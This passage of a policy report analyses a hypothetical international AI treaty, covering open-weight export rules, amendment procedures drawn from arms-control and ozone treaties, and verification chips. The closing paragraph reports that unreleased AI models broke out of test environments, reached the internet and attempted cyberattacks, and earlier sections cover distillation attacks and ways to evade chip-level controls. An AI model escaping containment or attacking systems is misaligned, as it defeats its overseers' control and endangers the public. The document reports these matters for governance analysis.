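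On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would exclude technology already in the public domain. Xie and Huang report that, according to the ministry, open-sourcing a restricted technology would count as an export, but with an automatic licence that officials grant more or less on filing. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would also be an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website or an app would not.

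Exporters had to start registering certain transfers at once, while the consultation on the full rules ran until 15 November. Within a week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The draft also prohibits exporting AI technology for generating malicious code, and restricts AI that helps find software flaws. It is less clear how officials would treat a general-purpose open model that is good at both.

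MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* mainly regulates hardware and training. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-parties, and clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. The draft's limit on post-training would cover any further training of a model that existed before the treaty, so nobody could legally use an old open-weight model as the starting point for a much larger run.

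These rules would make published weights harder to improve, but people could still run them. Sixteen H100s, which the drafters price at about $500,000, have 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The rules would also allow light modification, because training below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval.

### Article 4 on five cases

Before applying Article 4, a lawyer would have to decide which systems it covers. The most natural reading is that it covers models above the 10^26 FLOP limit in Article 1, since that is the only measurement in the agreement. But open-weight models are often trained with much less compute. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 x 10^24 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the limit. Article 4 would therefore miss many of the models that cross borders most freely. A government could instead argue that it covers any model with similar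 abilities, but the parties would then need a test of similarity. The five cases below assume that the original model is covered.

Weights published before signature would be the most common case. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, made the weights of GLM-5.3 public in October 2026, around the time Beijing proposed its controls, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A treaty does not normally apply to acts completed before it took effect, so such a release would be lawful. But the files would remain on download sites, some of them run by American companies. A government seeking tighter control could call every new download a fresh transfer and demand that the sites remove the files. The developer's home government would answer that the transfer was complete on the day of release. People could keep copying the files among themselves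 whichever government won the dispute.

If a Chinese company publishes a covered model a year after signature, people in every non-party state can download it, so on a literal reading China has failed to prevent a transfer. China might reply that publication is not a transfer because the company did not send the model to anyone in particular. That reply would be awkward, because China's own draft rules treat open-sourcing as an export. The United States would have a similar problem if it argued that publication is a transfer, because American export law has generally left publication unrestricted.

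The third case is a model modified in a state outside the treaty. A laboratory there downloads a model and trains it further, making it much better at finding flaws in software. The laboratory has no duties under the agreement, and Article 4 restricts only transfers from parties to non-parties, so it would not stop the laboratory from sending the improved model to users in the United States or China. If someone used it in an attack, the victims would probably blame the country where the original developer was based. That country's government would argue, perhaps correctly, that the dangerous ability came from the later training.

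Distillation raises a harder question about what counts as a "system". A small model trained on a covered model's outputs has its own weights, and its developer may have bought those outputs through an ordinary subscription, so on a literal reading nobody has transferred a covered system. American companies would object to that reading. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude in October 2026 and restricted users' ability to edit the conversation history. But the American complaint is mostly about Chinese companies. Article 4 covers only transfers to non-parties, and China would be a party, so even the broadest definition of "system" would not address the main dispute.

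The last case is a leak, such as the one in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company had begun sharing them with approved researchers. Under Article 4 this would look like a plain breach, because the parties "shall prevent" transfers and one happened. The government concerned would argue that it had promised reasonable precautions rather than perfect security. International lawyers distinguish between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to make a proper effort, and the wording of Article 4 is closer to the first. That strict reading would give governments a reason to hide leaks, but under the more lenient one a government could pass off a deliberate release as a theft.

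### What each side would want

China has more to lose from a strict clause because its companies lead in open-weight models. Webster lists several benefits for China. The models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and help start-ups attract investors and staff. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips, so they benefit when customers run the models on their own machines. Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" in a speech in July 2026.

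Webster warns against treating that line as settled policy, since the same speech asked for better safeguards against loss of control. He thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, because the state already closely watches the domestic internet, and thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely cause. AsiaOne carried a report that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the October proposal as a sign that Beijing is keeping the supply open while making clear that it could end.

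The American position is mixed as well. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open-source and open-weight models, and Zhou found no blanket ban on Chinese ones as of October 2026. Washington was relying instead on government procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. The leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, and cheap Chinese alternatives limit what they can charge. Chinese negotiators would therefore suspect a commercial motive behind any American proposal to restrict the publication of model weights, and American negotiators would be suspicious of a Chinese proposal to exempt it.

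The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, though the gap depends on the measure. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its capabilities index to estimate an average gap of about three months. Around the same time, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American leaders. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closing the gap quickly and that analysts thought tighter regulation might be imminent. The gap seems wider for some dangerous abilities. Webster cites an American and British government assessment that rated top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber capability.

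These figures all compare released models, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Still, if the newest closed model caused an incident, negotiators might have only about six months before anyone could download a comparable one. They could not leave "covered systems" undefined for seven years, as SALT did with "heavy".

### The arguments for openness and restriction

Published weights let outside researchers examine a model directly instead of relying on its developer's account. Hospitals and governments can run a model without sending their data abroad, and no foreign company can cut them off. Open weights also reduce the advantage that Article 3 would give incumbents. DeepSeek adds that open weights strengthen society's defences, presumably because people protecting computer systems get the same tools as attackers.

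The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that nobody can take back a dangerous release that a government wrongly allowed, whereas a developer can still publish a harmless model after a mistaken three-month delay. This argument's strength depends on how much a model adds to what people can already download, and on whether defenders can use it faster than attackers. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but a society needs much longer to prepare for a new pathogen, so a sensible rule might be much stricter about biology than about most cyber abilities.

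DeepSeek's policy shows one way to write such distinctions into a rule. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The company assigns each model a tier in each area. If it plans to publish a model, it tests that model without the safeguards that run on its servers. Approval for the hosted service does not count as approval for open weights. Liu describes the tiers as follows.

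| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models available through controlled channels | The committee's approval, and a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines |

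This is more precise than anything in Article 4, but the tiers depend on what other companies have published. If a competitor released a model that was better at designing pathogens, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. That is reasonable for one company, because withholding the second model would protect few people, but if every company followed the same rule, each release would make the next one easier. The American rule of 2025 had the same weakness. A treaty would need at least some limits that do not depend on what people have already published. The policy is also voluntary, and Liu doubts that companies will always keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

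### A clause that would settle the five cases

A minimal clause would have to decide which models it covers, whether publication and online access count as transfers, what happens to weights that are already public, when a modified or distilled model needs its own approval, and how hard a government must try to prevent leaks. An invented version might read:

> Article 4. A covered model is one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or one that the technical committee lists for its abilities. No party shall allow anyone under its jurisdiction to publish the weights of a covered model, or send them to a non-party, until the committee has tested the model without its safeguards and approved the release. This article does not apply to weights published before signature or to online access. A modified version needs new approval if the added training exceeds one percent of the original compute. A model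 trained on a covered model's outputs needs approval if the committee lists it. Parties shall take the security measures in the Annex and report any leak within 72 hours.

The one percent rule would be safe only if the committee's testers tried to remove a model's refusals before approving it. They would then know what a two-hour modification could do, and small companies could adapt approved models without asking anyone. The clause would still not bind laboratories in non-party states. The parties could slow the spread of those laboratories' models a little by banning their own download sites from hosting them.

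China would probably object to a committee that could block its companies' releases. Negotiators could offer a weaker arrangement in which each government approves its own companies' models, using common tests, and gives the other parties 30 days' notice. Or they could exempt open-weight models altogether, in a single line. The exemption would leave a large gap in the agreement, but every party would know about it, and no government would be relying on its own interpretation of the text, as the Americans did in 1972.

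If none of these was acceptable by the end of the conference, the parties could still agree that nobody would publish a new covered model for 90 days while talks on this one article continued. Developers would lose some of their lead but could publish afterwards. Without the pause, a developer could release a model before the parties agreed on what "transfer" means, and governments could not undo that release.

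## Agreements that cannot be amended in time

A crisis conference would leave many changes for later, such as lowering the training limit or defining "covered systems". Article 5 of the specimen agreement requires the consensus of all parties for any amendment and provides no quicker procedure. The Annex in Article 3 is part of the text, so even correcting a company's name might need every party's consent. For example, the maker of Grok was called xAI in 2025 and is now SpaceXAI.

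### How treaties change

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, a formal amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification usually takes years. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases in October 2016, but it did not take effect until January 2019, and the United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

A technical adjustment is quicker because governments consent to the procedure in advance, when they ratify the original treaty. A committee, or the parties by vote, can then change a number or a list without sending the change back to every legislature. In the cases below, the process took between one and two years. Drafters usually confine the procedure to minor matters. In the 1996 nuclear test ban, for example, it covers only certain parts of the protocol and two annexes, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

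The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, changed in three other ways. One was a protocol, a later agreement that adds to or alters an earlier one. The two governments signed it in 1974, cutting the permitted defence sites from two each to one, and it took effect in 1976 after both had ratified it. When a treaty has many parties, a protocol normally binds only those that join it.

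In 1985 the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty without changing its text, announcing that it allowed tests of space-based defences that used new technologies. The Soviet government and many American senators disagreed, and the Clinton administration returned to the older interpretation in 1993. One government can announce a new interpretation in a day, but the others need not accept it. If all the parties agree on one, they can adopt it at a single meeting without ratification. The parties to the specimen agreement could settle the meaning of "covered systems" in this way, but they could not use reinterpretation to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

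The treaty ended when the United States withdrew. American officials wanted a missile defence that it prohibited, and Russia would not agree to amend it, so President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001. Withdrawal needs nobody's consent, so a treaty that is too hard to amend can lose a party that might have accepted a revised version. The specimen agreement has no withdrawal clause, so under the Vienna Convention a party could leave only if the treaty's nature or the parties' intentions implied that right. It would also have to give a year's notice, though a determined government would probably leave without meeting either condition.

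An expiry clause ends a treaty on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. The deadline forces them to reconsider the terms, but leaves them with no agreement if they don't renew the treaty in time.

### Article 5 and the value of a veto

Suppose each party has a 95 percent chance of accepting a sensible correction, independently of the others. The chance that all n parties accept is 0.95^n, which is 90 percent for two parties, 60 percent for ten and 8 percent for 50. Real governments influence one another, and diplomats can win over a reluctant one, so the odds may be better. But they will be much worse if even one party has a strong reason to refuse.

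An outdated definition can give a country a reason to oppose updating it. Three years after signature, for example, one country's companies might have become the best at training powerful models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Chinese companies, which are short of advanced chips, have a strong incentive to develop that skill, and American companies are developing it too. If the other parties proposed cutting the limit to 10^24 FLOP, the leading country could protect its companies' advantage by objecting, which would keep the old limit in force. Objecting would do it little harm, because it could ask for more study instead of defending the loophole in public.

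The country could also demand something in return for its consent, perhaps access to better chips. It could probably demand more as training methods improved, because the loophole would become more valuable to its companies and more worrying to everyone else.

### Three procedures in use

Article VIII of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) sets one of the hardest amendment rules in arms control. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can call a conference to discuss it. Approval requires a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board. The same combination of states must then ratify the amendment, which binds only those that do so. The drafters took much of this from the 1963 test ban (Hansard, 1963), but gave many more states a veto.

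Nobody has amended the NPT. According to Scher and colleagues, the parties have adapted it through review conferences every five years, which work by consensus and leave the text as it is. Deciding how long the treaty should continue was much easier, because Article X left that decision to a simple majority after 25 years. The parties extended it indefinitely in May 1995, at a conference that lasted less than four weeks, and no legislature had to ratify the decision.

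The Chemical Weapons Convention makes its lists of chemicals easier to amend than its main articles. A single negative vote defeats an amendment to the articles, and every state that voted for it must ratify it before it takes effect, according to the text reproduced by FAS. To change a list, a state sends a proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change, the parties have another 90 days to object, and if none does, the change is approved. If a party objects, the annual conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the OPCW notifies them.

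The parties first added chemicals to the lists after the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing these agents on 16 October 2018, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* reports that Russia objected but relented after making its own proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. Costanzi Research says they took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal.

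Without an objection, the whole process would have taken about a year, so Russia's resistance added roughly eight months. Russia could delay the change but could not block it alone, which may help explain why it settled for a trade. The procedure was only part of the problem, because a government has to decide to use it. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the Novichok programme in the 1990s, but governments left the agents off the lists for more than two decades. According to Chemistry World, they were the first additions since the convention took effect in 1997.

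The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, provides the most useful precedent for Article 1. Its parties can adjust how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or consume, and how fast they must cut it. According to the text reproduced by METI, Japan's economy ministry, parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. They must make every effort to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote.

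That majority originally had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users considerable power. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 (published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat) replaced this requirement with separate majorities of developing and developed countries, so neither group can impose an adjustment on the other. According to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adopted adjustment is "binding on all Parties" and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

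The parties have used this procedure repeatedly. They adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, which took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the process took at least 14 months.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol still requires a formal amendment. In September 1997 the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at one meeting, according to a notice in the International Environmental Agreements Database. The adjustments bound every party by the middle of 1998, but the amendment took effect in November 1999, and only for the states that had ratified it.

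The table compares these procedures with the pace of AI. The last column assumes that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year.

| Procedure | Who can block a change | Recorded use | Time from proposal to effect | Fall in compute needed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT amendment | Any nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, or any party on the IAEA's board | None | No example | No example |
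| Chemical Weapons Convention, change to a list | More than a third of the states voting; one objection causes delay | Novichok agents, 2018–2020 | 20 months | 19-fold |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | More than a third of the states voting, or half of either group | Vienna adjustments, 1995–1996 | At least 14 months | 8-fold |

A proposal filed on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, would take effect on 7 December 2026 if it moved at the speed of the Novichok decision. Even a good technical procedure from an older treaty is therefore too slow for AI if drafters copy it unchanged.

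But 12 of the 14 months in the Vienna case were notice and waiting periods, which are meant to give governments time to prepare and chemical companies time to change their plants. A company can cancel a planned training run much faster than it can rebuild a factory. If negotiators of an AI agreement cut each six-month period to 30 days, the same procedure could finish in about four months, during which the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.8.

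### MIRI's revision article

MIRI has published two quite different versions of its revision article, which the table compares. One is *Article XIV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a ban on superintelligence. The other is in the paper by Scher and colleagues, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) follows that version.

| Change | Website version | Paper |
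|---|---|---|
| Definitions and methods | Technical secretariat, with a majority of the Executive Council | Technical body, but any Council member can veto |
| Urgent change to a training limit | No special rule in the revision article | The technical body's head can act at once, for 30 days |
| Amendment of the articles | All parties must accept, with no negative votes | Consensus of the Council |
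| Proposals from other parties | Considered if a third of the parties agree | The Council may ignore them |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

The website version would handle an outdated definition well, because no single government could block a change to it. But a majority could just as easily loosen the rules. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* requires two-thirds of the Council to exempt a particular activity, such as medical AI, from the training limit. If the limit itself counts as a definition or a method, a bare majority could raise it for everyone, and it seems wrong that the broader change would need fewer votes.

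The website's amendment rule also treats a change recommended by the Council as approved if no party objects within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for changes to its lists, but there an objection leads to a vote. In MIRI's version an objection appears to block the change. A country might also accept an amendment by default because its legislature was in recess and never discussed it.

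The agreement proposed in the paper by Scher and colleagues would give vetoes only to the Council's members, at first the United States and China. The two could make changes very quickly when they agreed. But either could block the correction of a limit that favoured its own companies, and together they could rewrite the articles for every other member. A country that disliked the result could withdraw, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

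The 30-day rule is the paper's best protection against delay. If a new training method made the existing limit unsafe, the technical body's head could lower it that day, and the founders would have a month to decide whether to keep the change. Either founder could let the change lapse, but it would know that the technical body considered the old limit dangerous.

A review every three years would help much less, since the training limit could be badly out of date before the first review. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter. The conference would also have no power to change the text.

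### Rules that update inside the chip

After countries amend a treaty, governments and companies still have to apply the new rule. The guarantee processors proposed for verification could speed that up by enforcing the rules inside each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would stop working unless their owners regularly installed an update, perhaps every three months.

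Aarne and Petrie explain how governments could control the updates. The manufacturer would build into each processor the public keys of several "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. Each approver would hold a matching secret key for signing updates. The processor would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them. Each update would also carry an expiry date, so nobody could keep using the old rules indefinitely.

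This could bring a new limit into force on millions of chips within weeks, but every approver would still have to sign it, so the most risk-tolerant government would in effect set the limit. A refusal could also do more damage than under Article 5, because the chips would lock if the old rules expired without replacement. One government could therefore threaten to shut down much of the world's AI industry.

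Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the old rules during a disagreement. But with three approvers, two could still threaten the third by withholding an extension. If a single signature were enough to extend the rules, a government could agree to stricter ones in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running, but a government might claim that some chips had been lost in transit.

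A voting system would remove each state's automatic veto. If an update needed seven of ten votes, a state would need four votes to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand that many, partly because other states could otherwise write rules that slowed down the major states' chips.

Another possible design is a ratchet, under which the rules could only become more permissive. After a serious incident, governments might start by banning nearly all large computations on the new chips and then gradually approve safe ones. This suits a crisis because no one has to define every danger in advance. But if better methods later made small training runs dangerous, the ratchet would prevent governments from tightening the rules for them.

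Updates could not make a country add guarantee processors to chips that the original agreement did not cover. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments would have to keep renegotiating which chips the system covers.

### The risks of easy change

After an incident, governments would be mostly concerned with tightening the rules. Two years later, with no further incident and companies complaining about lost business, they might want to loosen them. Scher and colleagues consider a consensus rule useful because it helps an agreement withstand short-term pressure to relax its limits.

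Making limits easy to loosen could also discourage states from making costly commitments. Suppose a government is considering dismantling a large data centre because its rivals have accepted a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If a majority could raise the limit to 10^26 the following year, the government might lose both the data centre and the protection it had expected in return, so it would be safer to keep the chips.

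*Lit review of some international organisations* describes a trade-off in voting rules. As the required majority rises, decisions become harder to reach, but fewer states risk being outvoted. When its own security is at stake, a government will usually care more about being outvoted than about decisions being hard to reach.

Quick changes also bypass national legislatures. The US Senate might approve a treaty with a limit of 10^26, and a foreign majority could later cut it to 10^24. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American courts could not enforce decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. One reason was that letting an international body make domestic law would raise constitutional problems. The case did not concern formal adjustments, but it suggests that a quick change could bind the United States internationally without immediately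 binding its companies. Congress could reduce this gap by authorising an agency in advance to apply such changes.

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states accept flexibility despite these risks because they are often unsure who will gain most from an agreement. They may refuse a permanent deal but accept one they can renegotiate after seeing how it works. Renegotiation takes time and effort, so flexibility is worth having only when the uncertainty is large. Her main example is the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, while countries such as West Germany and Italy were wary of a permanent bargain. They compromised on a 25-year term, which ended with the 1995 decision.

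Her argument fits AI well, because governments signing after an incident would know little about which countries the limits would eventually favour. But the uncertainty is greater for some provisions than for others. Nobody can say what training limit will be appropriate in 2029, whereas inspectors will almost certainly still need access to data centres. Making the limit adjustable might even make the agreement more credible, since a promise to restrict dangerous models means little once companies can train them below the limit.

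### What should be easy to change

The parties should be able to change units, tests, lists of covered models and security standards quickly, because these will go out of date however carefully experts write them. Voting rules, inspection rights and the terms of withdrawal should be hard to change, because governments rely on them when they decide whether to join. Lowering the training limit should be much easier than raising it.

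A repaired Article 5, again invented, could give a technical committee limited authority over the details:

> Article 5. The technical committee may change the units, tests and lists used in this agreement, and may set the limit in Article 1 anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. A change that tightens the agreement binds all parties after 30 days unless a majority of them objects. A change that loosens it takes effect after six months unless any party objects. Other amendments require consensus and ratification by every party.

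Legislatures would know the possible range when they ratified the treaty, so the committee could not surprise them with a limit of 10^22. If methods improved sixfold a year, the range would still give diplomats more than two years to negotiate the next amendment.

The clause would still cause disputes. A new test might be stricter for one model and more lenient for another, and the parties would have to decide whether it tightened or loosened the agreement. A majority might also support a lower limit mainly because it would hurt the leading country's companies. The agreement should therefore require the committee to publish its technical reasons and apply each limit equally to all developers.

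The United States and China would probably each demand a veto over tightening as well. If so, the best substitute would be automatic annual cuts written into Article 1. Legislatures could approve the cuts once, and neither country could cancel them alone.

If the conference had no time to negotiate a new procedure, it could copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause almost word for word and replace each six-month period with 30 days. Copying this clause would be safer than copying the figure of 10^26 was, because governments have used the clause for more than three decades for a similar purpose, to change numerical limits as the science improves.

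## A flawed agreement compared with no agreement

The crisis conference might end before anyone has made these repairs, leaving governments with only the first draft of the specimen agreement to sign. Whether they should sign it depends on what would happen if they refused.

### Two comparisons

People who argue about a flawed agreement often compare it with different alternatives. A minister who calls the text better than nothing is comparing it with never having an agreement, while a critic who lists its defects is usually comparing it with a better agreement that negotiators might reach later, so both could be right.

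The 1963 test ban did well compared with no agreement, because the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere. It may have done badly compared with the agreement that could have been reached later without it. If public pressure would otherwise have produced a complete ban by 1970, say, the partial treaty prevented a better one, but nobody knows whether that would have happened.

Governments can stay in contact without an agreement. ABC News reported that the American and Chinese governments arranged their incident channel without a treaty. The fair comparison for a flawed agreement is therefore the present dialogue, plus whatever each government would do on its own after an incident.

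### What signing could cost

False assurance is the belief that an agreement has dealt with a danger when it hasn't. It does harm when people act on it. After signing the specimen agreement, leaders could tell voters that they had banned dangerous AI, even though developers could still train powerful models just below the limit. Legislators might then drop a domestic safety bill, and intelligence agencies might move analysts to other work. The public could end up less safe than if the conference had produced no agreement.

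Shortly before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary that gives two historical warnings. The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose signatories spent years planning their fleets around its limits before Japan left and built without restriction. The second is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

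Neither case is as clear as R Street suggests. Japan gave public notice two years before the limits ended, so the other navies may have lost time under the treaty, but they were not deceived. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper on how such agreements should end, even treats the naval treaty as a relative success. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better example of false assurance. But the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, so it would probably have had none in the 1970s even without a treaty.

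Signing could also make a better agreement politically harder to reach. A president who had just persuaded two-thirds of the Senate to accept the specimen agreement would be reluctant to come back a year later with a corrected version, and voters who thought the problem was solved would not demand one.

Finally, the agreement would give some companies a reason to defend its flaws. Developers in the Annex would lobby to keep their exemption, and companies that had become good at training just below 10^26 FLOP would oppose a lower limit.

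### What refusing could cost

Without a deal, developers would keep racing. Many say they would like to slow down but cannot because competitors would overtake them. Governments have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Governments would also rely more on unilateral measures. Export controls are the mildest of these, and a frightened government might go much further. MIRI's draft treaty would allow "protective actions" against a project to build superintelligence, from sanctions to narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort. The draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. It would require a state that took such action to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop.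 Without a treaty, a state could attack a rival's data centre without publishing either.

The specimen agreement would do little to prevent this. It has no procedure for settling disputes, so a government that suspected cheating would have a new grievance but no new way to address it. The incident channel might be more useful in such a crisis, if it were ready by then.

### An example with invented numbers

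All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without a deal, the risk of a disaster is 4 percent a year, or about 12 percent over three years.

A flawed deal removes 2 points in the first year, 1 in the second and none in the third, as its definitions go out of date. A good deal removes 3 points a year. But it cannot start until the second year, and negotiators who refuse the flawed deal reach it only with probability q. Over three years, the expected reductions in risk are

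Flawed deal: 2 + 1 + 0 = 3

Waiting: q(3 + 3) = 6q

Waiting is therefore better only if q is above 0.5.

This treats the flawed deal as permanent. Suppose instead that with probability a, the parties upgrade it to the good deal after one year. The flawed deal then removes 2 points in the first year. After that, it removes 6 more if the upgrade succeeds and 1 more if it fails:

2 + 6a + (1 − a) = 3 + 5a

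If a is 0.2, the total is 4 points, and waiting is better only if q is above 0.67.

Now suppose that false assurance adds 1 point of risk in every year that the deal stays unamended. That always includes the first year, and includes the other two if the upgrade fails:

3 + 5a − 1 − 2(1 − a) = 7a

If the parties can never upgrade the deal, a is zero and so is the total, which means they gain nothing from the deal.

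| Assumptions about the flawed deal | Risk removed over three years | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrade, no false assurance | 3 points | 0.50 |
| 20 percent chance of an upgrade, no false assurance | 4 points | 0.67 |
| No upgrade, with false assurance | 0 points | 0 |
| 20 percent chance of an upgrade, with false assurance | 1.4 points | 0.23 |

A somewhat stronger false assurance would make the flawed deal worse than none. If the false assurance added 1.5 points a year instead of 1, the total would be 8a − 1.5, and the deal would reduce risk only if the chance of an upgrade exceeded about 19 percent.

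In this example, the case for waiting depends on signing making good terms less likely after a year, or on false assurance doing more harm than the table assumes. If signing had no effect on the chance of getting good terms after a year, a and q would be equal. Signing would then be better in every row of the table where that chance is above zero, because 3 + 5q and 7q are both more than 6q.

The comparison also depends on the length of the period and when a good deal could start. Over five years instead of three, a good deal would remove 12 points, and waiting would beat a permanent flawed deal that gave no false assurance if q was above 0.25. But if a good deal could not start until the third year of the original three, it would remove at most 3 points, and waiting could never beat the same flawed deal.

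History gives only a rough idea of a and q. States have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They tried for six years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention and failed. The comprehensive test ban came 33 years after the partial one and is still not in force. The ozone treaties are the encouraging case. Governments signed the Vienna Convention, which contained no binding cuts, in March 1985 and followed it with the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. But states that hold out for a later agreement may not get one either. After a failed AI conference the fear would fade, and the Trump administration already opposes global rules. Both probabilities look low for the specimen agreement, so the size of the false assurance is especially important.

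### How the flaws interact

An outdated definition in Article 1 would do little harm if the parties could lower its limit within a month, but Article 5 lets any party keep the old limit in force for years. Article 3 gives governments with companies in the Annex a reason to do so, since reopening the text would put the exemption at risk.

The lack of verification also makes the agreement harder to correct. The parties cannot fix a definition until they notice that it has stopped working, and the best evidence of that is inside the laboratories. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they have a 60 percent chance of noticing a problem in time and, if they do, a 50 percent chance of agreeing on a correction. The chance of a correction is then 0.6 x 0.5, or 30 percent. If verification raised the first figure to 90 percent, the chance would rise to 45 percent. If a better amendment rule raised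 the second figure to 90 percent instead, it would rise to 54 percent, and with both repairs it would reach 81 percent.

Better verification could also make governments willing to accept stricter terms. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that better verification could expand the scope for cooperation between the two countries.

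The unclear scope in Article 4 is harder to fix by amendment, because weights can't be recalled once a developer has published them. This is a reason to settle how the agreement treats open weights before countries sign, even if other definitions have to wait.

Some flaws partly offset each other. Published weights weaken the advantage the Annex gives incumbents, because unlisted companies can build on a free model. A loophole that lets everyone train powerful models below the limit has a similar effect. Closing the loopholes but keeping the Annex could therefore make the agreement safer but less fair.

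In the earlier example, raising the chance of an upgrade from zero to 20 percent removes one more point of risk, even without false assurance. Doubling the flawed deal's second-year risk reduction from 1 point to 2 would have the same effect. Negotiators with one day left might find it easier to write a review procedure than to find a limit that would still work in the second year.

### MIRI's case against waiting

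Scher and colleagues at MIRI think governments should stop the development of superintelligence soon, mainly because nobody can predict at what point AI will become dangerous. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver doesn't know where the edge is but knows it is getting closer.

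Delay would also make the eventual agreement harder to design. As long as no dangerous model exists, governments can ban large training runs and leave people free to use the models they already have. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must also control how people run it, which takes much more intrusive inspection. More chips will have spread around the world by then, and some states may have built secret data centres. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet.

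If they are right, a good agreement becomes less effective the longer governments wait for it. Suppose that after a year's delay it could remove only 2 points of risk a year instead of 3. Waiting would then be worth 4q, and q would have to be above 0.75 for waiting to beat even the permanent flawed agreement.

Part of their warning may already have come true. Scher said in August 2025 that, to his knowledge, nobody had trained a dangerous model. In October 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) described several incidents in which powerful unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. A treaty that restricted only training would leave models like these in use.

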